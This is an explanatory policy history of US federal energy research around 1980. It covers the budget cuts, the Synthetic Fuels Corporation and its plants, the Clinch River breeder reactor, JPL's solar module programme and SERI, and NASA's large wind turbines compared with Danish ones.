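### Did the deficit force the cuts?

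Reducing the deficit was one of the administration's stated aims, but OMB wrote in an August 1982 letter, printed with GAO's report, that the president would have proposed the same energy cuts even with a larger research budget. It argued that demonstrations of solar building design were too close to the market, that some work on truck engines carried too little technical risk, and that drawing power from warm ocean water promised too little return.

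GAO was not fully convinced, because department managers had built their proposals to fit spending targets from the start and the $3 billion reduction had forced quick decisions. Budget limits probably made some cuts deeper, but they do not explain why energy research lost so much while other research gained.

In 1995 dollars, the department's total budget request rose from $15.6 billion for fiscal 1980 to $17.9 billion for fiscal 1985, according to the American Physical Society. The request for defence nearly doubled, from $5.6 billion to $10.9 billion, while the request for energy research fell by more than half, from $7.1 billion to $3.4 billion. The Society attributes much of the decline to the arms race and the shift of money into weapons programmes. Weapons programmes did compete with energy research for money, but OMB's letter suggests that the administration would have cut energy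 research anyway.

### Had the projects already disappointed?

Criticism of the big projects predated Reagan. In 1978 GAO's *Fossil Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration* faulted the department for having no formal priorities among competing processes and no clear test of when a project was ready for its next phase. Some of the proposed plants were too small to yield the necessary data, and others were larger than they needed to be. GAO returned to the subject two years later in *Need for a System to Establish Priorities Among Fossil Energy Technologies*. It wanted better management, though, and did not ask the government to stop building demonstrations.

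Most of the cancelled coal plants had never operated, so poor performance in operation can't explain their cancellation. The Department of Energy spent about $254 million on the two largest, both meant to turn coal into cleaner fuels, and cancelled them before construction. It cited success as a reason to spend less on renewables, telling GAO in 1986 that research in the 1970s had proved the concept for most renewable technologies and established an industry. Disappointment better explains the end of the Clinch River breeder reactor, whose economic case had weakened well before Congress stopped funding it.

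### Did the public lose interest?

The economist Anthony Downs offered a more general account of why governments take up problems and drop them. In a 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology", he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts and campaigners know about a problem, but most people pay it little attention.
2. A crisis alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem.
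3. People realise how much real progress would cost.
4. Intense interest gradually fades as other issues compete for attention.
5. The problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", a phrase that Matthew Cahn quotes in a summary of the model. Average attention stays higher than before the crisis, and agencies created during it may keep promoting the cause.

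Energy broadly fits the model. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by comparing 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and mid-1982 with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public concern about energy and government reorganisation of energy bodies both peaked in the 1970s. Of the 74 changes to energy bodies, 40 came in that decade, which the paper extended to mid-1982. Of those 40, 26 replaced existing organisations, as ERDA and then the Department of Energy did.

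But they grouped the polls by decade, which is too coarse to show whether interest faded before the 1981 cuts. They also doubted that an issue driven by outside events, such as a war or an energy crisis, would go through the cycle as Downs described. A new shortage can restart the cycle at any time. In 2001 Gallup found that the share of Americans naming energy as the most important problem had jumped from 3 to 21 percent in a month.

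Over shorter periods, public concern about energy matches the budget poorly. According to *Public and the energy problem*, a review of Gallup polls from 1973 to 1977, concern peaked briefly during the embargo and again after Carter's energy message in April 1977. At other times, people worried far more about the economy. Yet Congress raised energy research funding by 46 percent after inflation in fiscal 1977, which began between those two peaks. If fading interest led quickly to cuts, they should have started in the mid-1970s.

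Gallup also asked people how serious the energy situation was. Resources' *Public perceptions of the energy problem* reports that 46 percent called it "very serious" in January 1974 and 44 percent after Carter's 1977 message. Gallup put the figure at 47 percent in 1979. Concern was therefore about as high in the 1979 crisis, the last before the cuts, as in the first.

People can also want the government to keep working on a problem after they stop naming it as the country's biggest. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes this pattern for pollution, and Farhar collected similar signs for energy. Americans were divided in 1981 over Reagan's proposal to close the Department of Energy, and in 1985 about 65 percent said the government should fund energy development. Even in April 1986, when oil was cheap, 73 percent expected the low prices to last less than a year. Less urgency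 may have made the cuts easier to pass, but the polls do not show that voters demanded them.

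## Why did the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and other large plants fail?

The large synthetic fuel plants failed mainly because companies had planned them for expensive oil, and oil became cheap before most of them were built. Three of the four best-known plants that opened made the fuel their engineers had promised, but at a cost above the market price. Congress also wrote problems into the law that founded the Synthetic Fuels Corporation (SFC), and the SFC's managers added others.

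### How the plan grew to $88 billion

The government had tried to make oil from coal before. Germany had fuelled much of its war effort that way, and in 1944 Congress authorised $30 million over five years for demonstration plants. The government extended the programme in 1948 but abruptly stopped funding it in 1953 (Gerali, 2017, *Science, Energy and Knowledge*). A new federal coal research office opened in 1961, but by the early 1970s it had not produced a commercial-scale plant either.

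President Ford proposed a far larger effort in 1975, a $100 billion corporation to finance energy projects. By then the first oil crisis had faded, and Congress never passed it. Carter made his proposal while the second crisis was still fresh. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013) describes how the proposed sums grew in 1979. A House committee proposed a $2 billion synthetic fuels programme, the full House approved $3 billion, and a Senate committee began considering $5 billion. Then Carter asked for $88 billion, in a plan that White House and Treasury staff had drafted in a hurry. The plan's goal was 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990, according to Time.

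Breetz found from presidential archives and interviews that no lobby had asked for anything on this scale. Oil companies and environmental groups opposed the plan, and the coal industry supported it only reluctantly. In her account, the president and both houses of Congress were competing to show leadership in a crisis, and interest groups bargained over the details afterwards.

Congress kept the $88 billion but divided it into stages (Rothberg, 1983, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*). The Energy Security Act authorised up to $20 billion at first. To get the other $68 billion, the SFC had to submit a strategy by June 1984 and win Congress's approval for it. The act also set national targets for production capacity equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

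### How the guarantees worked

Congress wanted private companies to build the plants and the SFC to share their risks. The act directed the SFC to try loan guarantees, price guarantees and promises to buy the fuel before lending money itself, and to take part-ownership of a project only as a last resort. No company could receive more than 15 percent of the assistance budget.

Loan guarantees were popular because they cost the government nothing as long as the borrower kept paying, according to LegiStorm's *Synthetic Fuels Policy*, a summary of a GAO review. But a single default could leave the government owing the full guaranteed amount at once. The auditors doubted that guarantees would persuade firms to build plants while imported oil was cheaper.

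Under a price guarantee, the government pays the producer the difference whenever the market price is below an agreed minimum. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the guaranteed price is $60 a barrel, the market price is $30 and the plant sells 10,000 barrels a day. The annual cost to the government is:

($60 − $30) × 10,000 × 365 = $109.5 million

The $60 is realistic, since the SFC proposed that price in 1983 for a larger shale project, according to GAO. With the same plant and the same guarantee, the cost depends entirely on the price of oil:

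| Market price per barrel | Government pays per barrel | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $60 or more | nothing | nothing |
| $45 | $15 | $55 million |
| $30 | $30 | $110 million |
| $15 | $45 | $164 million |

The bill therefore grows as the fuel becomes less needed. The government does at least pay when cheap oil is helping the rest of the economy, and it pays nothing in a shortage. Contracts also capped the total. With a $30 gap, a cap of $400 million would run out in less than four years.

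A price guarantee leaves the risk of bad engineering with the plant's owner, who collects nothing if the plant never produces fuel to sell. A loan guarantee shifts that risk to the government, which is liable for the guaranteed debt whether or not the plant works.

### How much did the corporation spend?

The SFC started slowly. Carter had filled its board with temporary appointments, and Reagan's new board did not have enough members to make decisions until October 1981. Reagan declared the corporation operational in February 1982. More than 90 groups submitted proposals in its first three rounds, and it rejected most of the proposals as too weak or immature.

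The rest were an odd mixture, as Hans Landsberg and Michael Coda described in Resources (1983). None of the first-round proposals survived 1982. Several of the later proposals still in negotiation involved tar sands, which the United States has far less of than coal or oil shale. Another was a project to make methanol from peat in North Carolina, which the SFC signed a letter of intent to support with up to $465 million.

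The SFC made its first binding award in July 1983, three years after Carter signed the act. Two of its presidents resigned amid controversy, in 1983 and 1984, and in the summer of 1985 the House voted 312 to 111 to end its funding, Time reported. Congress abolished it that December, effective April 1986.

Accounts of the SFC's cost range from under $2 billion to $88 billion because they count different things. GAO's *Alternative Fuels* (1987) gives the official totals from the Treasury money made available onwards:

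| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $88 billion | The most the SFC could have received over its lifetime |
| $20 billion | The first instalment authorised by the 1980 act |
| $16.5 billion | Treasury money made available to it, including $4.3 billion transferred from DOE |
| $7.9 billion | What remained available after cuts by Congress, by 1985 |
| $1.7 billion | What it had committed to four projects when Congress abolished it |

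The best single figure for the SFC's assistance is $1.7 billion, about a tenth of the money made available. This was a ceiling on future payments, mostly for price guarantees that cost nothing until a plant sold fuel. It includes $400 million in guarantees that the SFC took over from DOE. It excludes the SFC's running costs, which had reached $18.6 million by the end of fiscal 1982, and the largest loss of the period, which was on DOE's loan guarantee for the Great Plains plant.

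### What happened to the plants?

DOE started the three biggest projects under an interim programme, before the SFC was ready to make awards. The projects the SFC chose itself were smaller or came later.

| Plant | First federal backer | Main support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colony, Colorado: oil from shale | DOE | $1.1 billion loan guarantee | Exxon withdrew in 1982; never finished |
| Great Plains, North Dakota: gas from coal | DOE | Guarantee for loans of up to $2.02 billion | Owners defaulted in 1985; still running under a later owner in the mid-2020s |
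| Parachute Creek, Colorado: oil from shale | DOE | $400 million price guarantee; SFC offered $500 million more | Closed in 1991 |
| Cool Water, California: electricity from coal gas | SFC | $120 million price guarantee | Ran from 1984 to 1989 |
| Dow, Louisiana: gas from coal | SFC | $620 million price guarantee | Ran from 1987 to 1995 |

The SFC's fourth project was a heavy oil plant in Texas. The guarantees for Parachute Creek, Cool Water and Dow total $1.64 billion, so the Texas plant's share of the $1.7 billion was probably about $60 million.

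Colony was the largest planned venture, with a capacity of 45,000 barrels a day. Exxon, which owned 60 percent, withdrew in May 1982 after the estimated cost more than doubled from $3.5 billion. Landsberg and Coda calculated that Colony's oil would have cost about $100 a barrel. The partners had already spent about $1 billion, according to Time. The SFC cancelled the project's loan guarantee. House prices in nearby Mesa County fell by as much as half, and unemployment reached 15 percent.

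Five energy companies built the Great Plains plant to turn lignite, a low-grade coal, into gas. The plant breaks the coal down with steam, oxygen and heat, then recombines hydrogen and carbon into methane, the main component of natural gas. It was designed to produce 137.5 million cubic feet of gas a day, equivalent to about 23,000 barrels of oil. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) reports that the partners finished it on schedule in December 1984 and for less than planned, although its sulphur removal unit did not meet the state's pollution limits.

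The project's finances deteriorated while construction was going well. In January 1982, when DOE signed the loan guarantee, the partners expected to earn $2.2 billion before tax by the end of 1996. In September 1983, they expected to lose $1.2 billion over the same period, mainly because DOE had lowered its forecasts of energy prices. They still expected large profits by 2009, but their parent companies feared that a decade of losses would damage their credit.

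The partners asked the SFC for help, and in July 1985 it approved in principle up to $720 million in price guarantees, on condition that DOE ease the loan terms. DOE refused because it did not think the deal would keep the plant open at a reasonable cost to taxpayers. On 1 August the partners withdrew and defaulted on $1.54 billion. DOE could claim only the plant, not the parent companies' other assets.

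Refusing further aid was defensible. GAO's May testimony, *Impact of U.S. Synthetic Fuel Corporation's Proposed Financial Assistance* (1985), put the cost of selling the plant without that aid at $680 million to $757 million. If the government gave the aid and the partners left anyway, the cost could be $860 million to $1.5 billion.

DOE kept the plant running through a contractor. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) found that the plant generally produced more gas than its design capacity and took in $110.3 million more than it spent. The Los Angeles Times' *Persian Gulf Crisis Reopening Debate Over Synthetic Fuel* reported that Basin Electric Power Cooperative bought the plant in 1988 for $85 million. DOE valued the whole deal at $600 million, including tax credits that the buyer gave up. GAO thought this was $397 million too high, partly because DOE had counted cash it already owned. By GAO's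 figures, the sale recovered about an eighth of the defaulted loan.

The new owner raised output to 148 million cubic feet a day. According to the plant's chief operating officer, better operation and sales of by-products cut the cost of making a thousand cubic feet of gas from $6.75 in 1984 to $2.75 in 1990. The market price was about $1.90, so the plant made money only because long-term contracts obliged its customers to pay more. *The New Synfuels Energy Pioneers*, a history by Stelter that the owner published in 2001, reports that the plant also earned income from fertiliser sold to farmers and from carbon dioxide, which it had begun piping to Canada, where oil companies use it to push more oil out of old fields.

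Unocal's Parachute Creek plant heated shale to release oil. Unlike Great Plains, it had serious technical problems. Unocal finished building it in 1983, but the system for cooling and removing the used shale kept it from running properly. By the end of 1986, Unocal had spent $961 million on the plant, about twice what it had budgeted in 1981, and had only just begun to sell oil. The plant was designed to produce 10,400 barrels a day but was then producing at most 4,500.

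In October 1985, while Congress was already debating whether to end the synthetic fuels programme, the SFC offered Unocal another $500 million to add a combustor that would burn carbon left in the shale. It justified the award with a forecast that crude oil would cost $69 a barrel in 1996. Two commercial forecasters expected about $40 and $47. GAO recommended that the Treasury withdraw the money if Unocal failed to meet the terms. Unocal never installed the combustor, and it closed the plant in 1991 after producing between four and five million barrels, less oil than the United States imported in a day.

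The Cool Water and Dow plants turned coal into gas that could fuel power station turbines. Cool Water cost a little over twice its $120 million price guarantee and worked well from the start. When the demonstration ended in 1989, it could not compete with cheap natural gas, but a fertiliser maker later moved the gasification equipment to Kansas and used it there. Tampa Electric built a larger power station in Florida around the same Texaco process in the 1990s. After Dow's Louisiana plant closed, a power station in Indiana used Dow's process.

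### Landsberg's diagnosis

In 1986, Hans Landsberg, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, looked back on the SFC in the institute's magazine, Resources. He thought the corporation's troubles had deeper causes than the fall in oil prices, and gave three reasons.

Landsberg began with the production targets. He thought the aim should have been to learn what the plants cost and how they performed. Reaching 500,000 barrels a day would have taken ten plants of 50,000 barrels each, at $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion apiece, and nobody had yet built one. Each would burn as much coal as a very large power station and use untested technology. Congress had allowed only seven years to find the sites, build the plants and get them all running at full capacity.

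He also criticised how the government had set the budget. It based the $88 billion on rough estimates of what a new tax on oil companies' windfall profits would raise, not on the cost of any particular plants. Such a large sum encouraged everyone to think about production rather than research. His third complaint was that the SFC's managers judged applicants' creditworthiness like investment bankers when they should have been managing innovation.

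The criticism of the targets is convincing about the law, but less so about what the SFC did. In February 1982 its board concluded that the targets would be hard to meet and decided to support a variety of technologies instead. According to Landsberg and Coda, indecision between meeting the targets and supporting a variety of technologies had delayed the programme. They added that the delay may have been lucky, because a faster corporation could have been paying for several half-built plants when prices fell.

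Congress deserves much of the blame for the bankers' approach. *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980) quotes the act's stated purposes, which included financial assistance "in conjunction with private capital sources". GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Management of Demonstration Projects Would Be Limited* (1981) noted that the law barred the SFC from any direct role in building or running a demonstration project. Even a more adventurous board would have had to wait for companies to propose projects.

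Another flaw, identified in the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985), was that sponsors could get help only if they could not obtain credit elsewhere, which excluded any project that private lenders thought worth financing. The foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed subsidies for commercial plants but was willing to consider federal tests of whether the processes worked. Landsberg wanted a substantial public role in synthetic fuels, but he and the foundation agreed on the main point, that the government should have paid for information about synthetic fuels before trying to create an industry.

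Federal planners had considered this alternative in 1975, when they compared a programme of 350,000 barrels a day, designed mainly to provide information, with others of 1 million and 1.7 million. When Congress was creating the SFC, some people again argued for plants just large enough to reveal problems with engineering, safety and cost. The main objection was that a small programme would not impress OPEC. Landsberg and Coda replied that a large programme close to collapse had sent a much worse signal.

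The first plants to use a technology also produce expensive fuel. GAO cited a 1981 study by the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, which found that such plants tend to run far over budget and produce less than designed. Later plants using the same technology can cost less and run better, so a government that starts ten plants at once pays the higher cost of a first plant for all ten.

### Was it insurance?

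Defenders of the programme regarded it as insurance and thought it should not be judged by what the oil price later turned out to be. A spokesman for Great Plains told Time in 1985, "Just because it quit raining doesn't mean you stop fixing the roof."

Ralph Bayrer, a former SFC officer who was monitoring the surviving projects for the Treasury in 1990, told the Los Angeles Times that they had succeeded to the extent that they developed technologies the country could use if needed. The National Research Council later used the term "option benefits" for such technologies. Bayrer also wrote a history of the SFC, *The Saga of the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (2011).

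Defenders of the plants are right that the decision to build them looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. In 1980 none of the government's main forecasts showed real oil prices falling, and it was reasonable to fear another supply crisis. Paying something for protection made sense even if the plants would probably lose money.

But the kind and amount of insurance can still be judged by what people knew in 1980. The plants could not have helped much in a sudden embargo, because Great Plains took more than three years to build and any new plant based on its design would also have taken years. The emergency oil stockpile that Congress had authorised in 1975 could release oil within weeks. The existing plants also could not replace many imports. At full capacity, Great Plains and Parachute Creek together would have produced the equivalent of about 33,000 barrels a day, well under 1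 percent of net oil imports in 1986.

Synthetic fuels offered better protection against a long period of high prices, since companies would have time to copy a proven design. One working plant of each promising type provides most of that protection. The insurance argument therefore supports something like Cool Water, which tested a process at modest cost, much better than a target of 2 million barrels a day. Even then the protection was limited, as American companies still did not build a coal-to-oil industry when oil passed $100 a barrel in 2008.

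The SFC's few awards came closer to a sensible insurance policy than Congress's original plan did. Rothberg predicted in 1983 that the programme would support only about 8 to 12 projects, and it ended up with four. Rothberg also argued that a few successful plants might help the industry more than a riskier, less selective effort.

### Coal liquefaction and the Clinch River breeder

DOE's own demonstration projects ran into similar problems, although they had neither the SFC's bankers nor its production targets. DOE's two largest coal projects used solvent refining, in which operators dissolve crushed coal in hot oil, add hydrogen under pressure and remove the ash and much of the sulphur. SRC-I, in Kentucky, would have made a clean solid fuel, and SRC-II, in West Virginia, a liquid one.

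The SRC-I and SRC-II plants were each to process 6,000 tons of coal a day. The main pilot plant, at Fort Lewis in Washington state, handled at most 50 tons a day, so the engineers were planning a 120-fold increase in a single step. SRC-II alone was expected to cost about $1.4 billion. West Germany and Japan agreed in 1980 to pay a quarter each, but they and the United States abandoned the project in 1981. The Reagan administration also withdrew support for building SRC-I. Most of the $254 million that DOE spent on the two plants went to design.

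The Clinch River breeder reactor project in Tennessee lasted much longer. In 1972 its planners estimated the cost at about $700 million, of which electric utilities promised roughly $250 million. By 1983 the official estimate had risen to about $4 billion, and the government had to pay for nearly all of the increase because the utilities' contribution was essentially fixed.

The case for a breeder reactor rested on forecasts that electricity demand would grow quickly and uranium would become scarce. Both forecasts had weakened by 1977. Carter tried to stop the project that year, chiefly because he feared that breeders would spread plutonium suitable for weapons, but Congress kept paying for design work and components. Reagan revived the project, and workers began clearing the site in 1982. The Senate ended it in October 1983 by voting against further funding. By then the project had cost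 about $1.7 billion, and nobody had begun to build the reactor itself.

### Did politics start the projects too early and stop them too late?

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll offered a general explanation for such failures in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They studied six federal programmes to develop commercial technology, including Clinch River and synthetic fuels from coal, and judged most of them failures.

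Politicians face an election every few years, but research may take decades to pay off and attracts little notice in the meantime. A large construction project brings contracts and jobs at once, so politicians are tempted to build a big plant before researchers have settled whether the technology works or anyone will want it. Once spending begins, suppliers, workers and local politicians have a strong interest in continuing the project. Each taxpayer pays only a little for it, so few people campaign to stop it, even after its prospects have collapsed.

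There is strong evidence that these efforts started too early. The solvent refining plants were a huge jump from the pilot stage. Congress set the SFC's production targets before anyone in the country had run a commercial-scale synthetic fuel plant. The Clinch River planners were in a hurry to demonstrate a reactor that GAO later estimated might not be economical until after 2025.

Breetz's account of the SFC, however, does not fit the usual pattern of pork-barrel politics, in which groups or districts seek money for themselves. The main lobbies had not asked for an $88 billion corporation, but public alarm made a very large proposal attractive to politicians even without an organised group to benefit from it. This fits Cohen and Noll's point about elections, since a bold plan is useful to a politician long before anyone can tell whether it works. Their point about contracts and jobs matters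 less here.

The claim that politics ends projects too late fits Clinch River best. The project survived for six years after a president tried to cancel it. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had a stake in it, and Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader from 1981, supported it.

The synthetic fuels cases do not fit well with the claim that the government stops projects too late. The government dropped the solvent refining plants before construction, and Congress closed the SFC more than six years before it was due to stop making awards, with most of its money uncommitted. DOE refused to rescue Great Plains even though the plant was finished and employed nearly a thousand people. Keeping the plant open afterwards does not support the claim either, because the construction money was already spent and the gas sold for more than it cost to produce.

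Cohen and Noll argue that a project gains defenders as it spends money, which may explain the difference. Most of the synthetic fuel projects had spent little when oil prices fell and their corporate sponsors left, whereas Clinch River had been paying contractors for a decade. Parachute Creek had a large plant and a committed owner by 1985, and the SFC offered it $500 million more two months before Congress abolished the corporation.

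## What did the solar and wind programmes achieve, and what did the cuts cost them?

Federal research made solar panels far more durable and helped make them cheaper. In wind power, the government put much of its early money into giant turbines that never succeeded commercially, while Danish firms built an industry from small ones. The 1981 cuts ended most demonstration work and slowed the research that remained. The cuts probably delayed cheap solar power by less than the programme's supporters believe, because by the mid-1980s the industry lacked customers and large factories more than it lacked working technology.

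### The rise and fall of SERI

Congress provided for a federal solar laboratory in 1974, and the Solar Energy Research Institute (SERI), later renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), opened in Golden, Colorado, on 5 July 1977. Its staff worked mainly on photovoltaic cells, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, but also on wind, biofuels, solar heat and efficient buildings. According to NREL (2024), President Carter told a crowd there in May 1978 that "nobody can embargo sunlight".

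According to the *Laboratory History* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, as SERI is now called, the institute's budget rose from $90 million to $130 million in 1980 and its staff grew to nearly 1,000. In 1981 the new administration, which wanted to fund only long-term research, cut the budget to less than $30 million and the staff to 450.

In an interview republished by Evwind, Denis Hayes said that officials ended all of SERI's university contracts in one afternoon, including those of two Nobel Prize winners. Hayes, who had organised the first Earth Day in 1970, had run SERI since 1979. He criticised the cuts in a speech to the staff and lost his job the same day.

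In Westword's *These are challenging times for Colorado's renewable energy laboratory*, a former SERI researcher remembers that the layoffs hit demonstration staff hardest. Before the cuts, SERI had tried to create demand for solar energy. In 1980 it helped Denver builders put up energy-saving houses and opened them to the public. More than 100,000 people came in the first weekend, and the two-week event produced 31 sales contracts.

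Laboratory research survived on a much smaller budget. In 1983 SERI made a silicon cell that turned 18 percent of sunlight into electricity, a record at the time. The next year its scientists built the first practical multijunction cell, which stacks materials that absorb different colours of light. Satellites now use cells of this type. SERI also took over the federal wind research at Rocky Flats, near Denver, in 1984.

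SERI remained short of money throughout the decade. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported a budget of $58 million when SERI was 11 years old, about a third of the 1980 level after inflation. Its managers were looking to NASA and the Defense Department for more funding. President George H. W. Bush made SERI a national laboratory in 1991. It has been through several more rounds of cuts since, most recently in 2025 and 2026.

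### A price target for solar modules

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, ran the best-documented part of the solar programme. It had long experience with solar cells on spacecraft. Those cells worked well but cost about a hundred times too much for ordinary use on the ground.

In October 1973, just as the embargo began, researchers met at Cherry Hill, New Jersey, to plan a federal solar programme. They proposed spending $295 million over ten years on crystalline silicon, the material in most solar cells then and now. In January 1975, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) set up what became the Flat-Plate Solar Array Project. Flat-plate panels use sunlight without mirrors or lenses to concentrate it.

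*Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986), the final summary of the project, sets out the project's goals. By 1985, American industry was to be able to make modules, which are sealed panels of connected cells, for $0.50 per peak watt (one watt of output in strong, standard sunlight). The modules were to convert at least 10 percent of the light into electricity and last 20 years. The original plan also called for factories able to produce 500 megawatts a year, when American companies had made less than 0.1 megawatts in 1975.

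JPL's managers divided the price target among the manufacturing steps. In 1976 they allowed 3 cents a watt for purified silicon, 14 cents for turning it into thin sheets, 13 cents for making the cells and 20 cents for assembling the module. They paid several companies and universities to develop competing methods for each step, used a computer model of a factory to estimate what each method would cost, and dropped the weaker ones. They began with 11 processes for purifying silicon. The most successful, from Union Carbide, went from a pilot plant to a factory producing 1,200 tonnes a year.

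In all, JPL signed 256 contracts with 103 institutions. The project cost almost $235 million over 11 years, less than the $254 million DOE spent on two coal plants it never built.

### Buying modules in order to test them

JPL also bought modules from manufacturers in five rounds, called blocks, and toughened its test requirements over time. The power and efficiency figures below are for a representative module from each block.

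| Block | Years | Amount bought | Main change in requirements | Power (watts) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1975–76 | 54 kW | Basic heat and humidity tests on existing designs | 8 | 5.8 |
| II | 1976–77 | 127 kW | JPL specifications; tests of mechanical strength | 24 | 6.7 |
| III | 1978–79 | 259 kW | More uniform factory inspection | 26 | 7.4 |
| IV | 1980–81 | 26 kW of prototypes | Hail test | 54 | 9.1 |
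| V | 1981–85 | Small quantities | Longer temperature tests; test for overheating cells | 112 | 10.6 |

The quantities were tiny by power industry standards, but they gave young companies a customer that told them why their products broke. JPL put solar modules at 16 outdoor sites, from Alaska to the Panama Canal Zone, and supplied about 11,000 more for working solar systems. Its engineers received about 1,200 failure reports, analysed more than 435 failed modules, and gave the results to the manufacturers, which then had to correct the faults.

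Many faults were simple. Cells cracked, moisture got in, and the thin metal strips between cells broke after repeated heating and cooling. Manufacturers added duplicate connections and sealed the cells in plastic behind glass. A damaged or shaded cell could also overheat as the other cells in its circuit forced current through it, so later modules had bypass diodes, which let the current flow around the weak cell.

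Safety rules also needed new research, because nobody can switch off a solar module in daylight and a short circuit in one does not produce enough extra current to blow a fuse. JPL hired Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company, to work out suitable protection. The company's work led to a module safety standard and a new article on solar power in the 1984 National Electrical Code.

JPL's tests have outlasted the project. *Reliability Testing Beyond Qualification as a Key Component in Photovoltaic's Progress* (Wohlgemuth and Kurtz, 2011) traces the main international test for silicon modules, IEC 61215, back to the block purchases. The version it describes still subjects modules to 200 temperature cycles and to 25-millimetre ice balls fired at 23 metres a second, as Block V did. Researchers at NREL report that panels built to the Block V standards failed less often than earlier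 ones. But Wohlgemuth and Kurtz point out that manufacturers commonly offered 25-year warranties although no accepted test could confirm that a module would last that long.

### How far did solar modules improve?

Module prices fell by a factor of about 15 in 11 years, even after adjusting for inflation. Callaghan and McDonald give these prices:

| Date | Price per peak watt (1985 dollars) | What it refers to |
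|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $70–120 | Modules on sale |
| 1976 | $43 | Average of five manufacturers, Block I |
| End of 1977 | $20 | Average in JPL's third large purchase |
| 1983 | $5.65 | One megawatt for a Sacramento utility |
| 1985 | about $5 | Large commercial orders |
| Goal for 1985 | $1.07 | The original $0.50, adjusted for inflation |

JPL's work doesn't explain the whole fall in prices, which more than halved between the first purchase and the end of 1977, before most of the new manufacturing methods were ready. Gregory Nemet, an economist of energy technology, has suggested that part of the early decline came from a change of customers. Satellite builders needed the best cells at almost any price, while buyers on the ground accepted cheaper ones, and more companies competed to supply them.

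Durability improved at least as much as price. A typical module in 1975 lasted between six months and three years and had no warranty. By 1986 the major manufacturers gave ten-year warranties. Ordinary modules also roughly doubled in efficiency, from 5 percent in 1975 to about 8 to 11 percent for those JPL bought in 1984, which met or came close to the original goal. The reported rise to more than 15 percent compares ordinary modules of 1975 with the best prototype of 1986.

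Modules sold for far more than the project's price goal, but its analysts estimated that a factory producing 25 megawatts a year with the best methods available in 1985 could come close to the goal, selling modules profitably at $1.45 a watt. No such factory existed in 1985, when all American companies together made about 8 megawatts and the whole world made about 16. Callaghan and McDonald concluded that no serious technical barrier remained and that investors needed time to gain the confidence to build larger plants. The $1.45 estimate came from the people who had run the project, and it assumed that methods proven separately would work together at full scale.

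The cuts reached JPL as well as SERI. JPL's funding for crystalline silicon fell from $28.6 million in fiscal 1981 to $16.7 million in fiscal 1982. The government provided only about half the inflation-adjusted funding that the Cherry Hill researchers had recommended for the decade. In December 1981 DOE told JPL to stop preparing the technology for commercial use. JPL closed 12 of its 16 outdoor sites and stopped regular testing at the rest in 1984, and in 1985 DOE ordered it to end the project.

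Some of the abandoned work was close to what the industry later needed. JPL had not finished developing a cheaper type of reactor for making pure silicon. In 1981 it also stopped supporting work to improve wafers sawn from large single crystals, and concentrated on growing silicon in thin ribbons, which wastes less material than sawing. Nearly all solar modules now use sawn wafers. Companies kept improving them without JPL, so it is hard to say how much harm the decision did.

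### Why did NASA's large wind turbines fail?

NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio managed the federal programme for large wind turbines, with aerospace and engineering companies such as Boeing and General Electric as contractors. The planners thought utilities would want a few very large machines and that these would produce cheaper electricity. The planners moved to the megawatt scale within four years.

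| Turbine | First ran | Power | Rotor diameter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-0, Ohio | 1975 | 0.1 MW | 38 m | Used for experiments |
| MOD-0A, four sites | 1977–80 | 0.2 MW | 38 m | Supplied local utilities until the early 1980s |
| MOD-1, North Carolina | 1979 | 2 MW | 61 m | Noise complaints; broke down in 1981 and did not return to service |
| MOD-2, five machines in western states | 1980–82 | 2.5 MW | 91 m | An overspeed accident and cracked shafts; never sold in quantity |
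| MOD-5B, Hawaii | 1987 | 3.2 MW | 98 m | Ran into the 1990s; no successor |

The engineers drew on experience with aircraft and helicopters to design light machines with two blades. But wind near the ground is uneven, and gusts bent and shook the structures in ways nobody yet understood well. On MOD-1 the blades turned downwind of the tower. Each blade thumped as it passed through the disturbed air there, and people living nearby could hear it.

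Every fault was expensive to correct because each turbine was enormous and there were only about a dozen. By the time the engineers learned what was wrong with one design, they were already building the next. Oil and gas prices then fell, utilities lost interest, and the large manufacturers left the business.

Danish companies started with much smaller turbines. In the mid-1970s the carpenter Christian Riisager sold turbines of 22 to 30 kilowatts, and by about 1980 makers of farm equipment such as Vestas were selling 55-kilowatt machines. They used three blades on the upwind side of the tower, a heavy but reliable arrangement that the engineer Johannes Juul had proved at Gedser in the 1950s. When a part broke, the maker strengthened it in the next batch. Danish firms took about twenty years to reach the turbine size that NASA had tried within four years.

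Public policy helped Danish turbine manufacturers. From 1979 the Danish government paid 30 percent of a turbine's price, but only if the test station at Risø, a national laboratory, had approved the design. Owners also published figures for how much electricity their turbines produced and how often they broke down. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's block purchases had a similar effect on solar modules, since in both cases manufacturers had paying customers and a demanding independent tester.

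American subsidies gave Danish turbine makers their largest market. Tax credits set off a rush to build wind farms in California in the early 1980s, and Danish firms supplied thousands of turbines. Many American machines broke down. When the federal credits ended in 1985, orders collapsed, and the Danish firm Vestas became insolvent the following year. Its owners then rebuilt it as a company that made only wind turbines.

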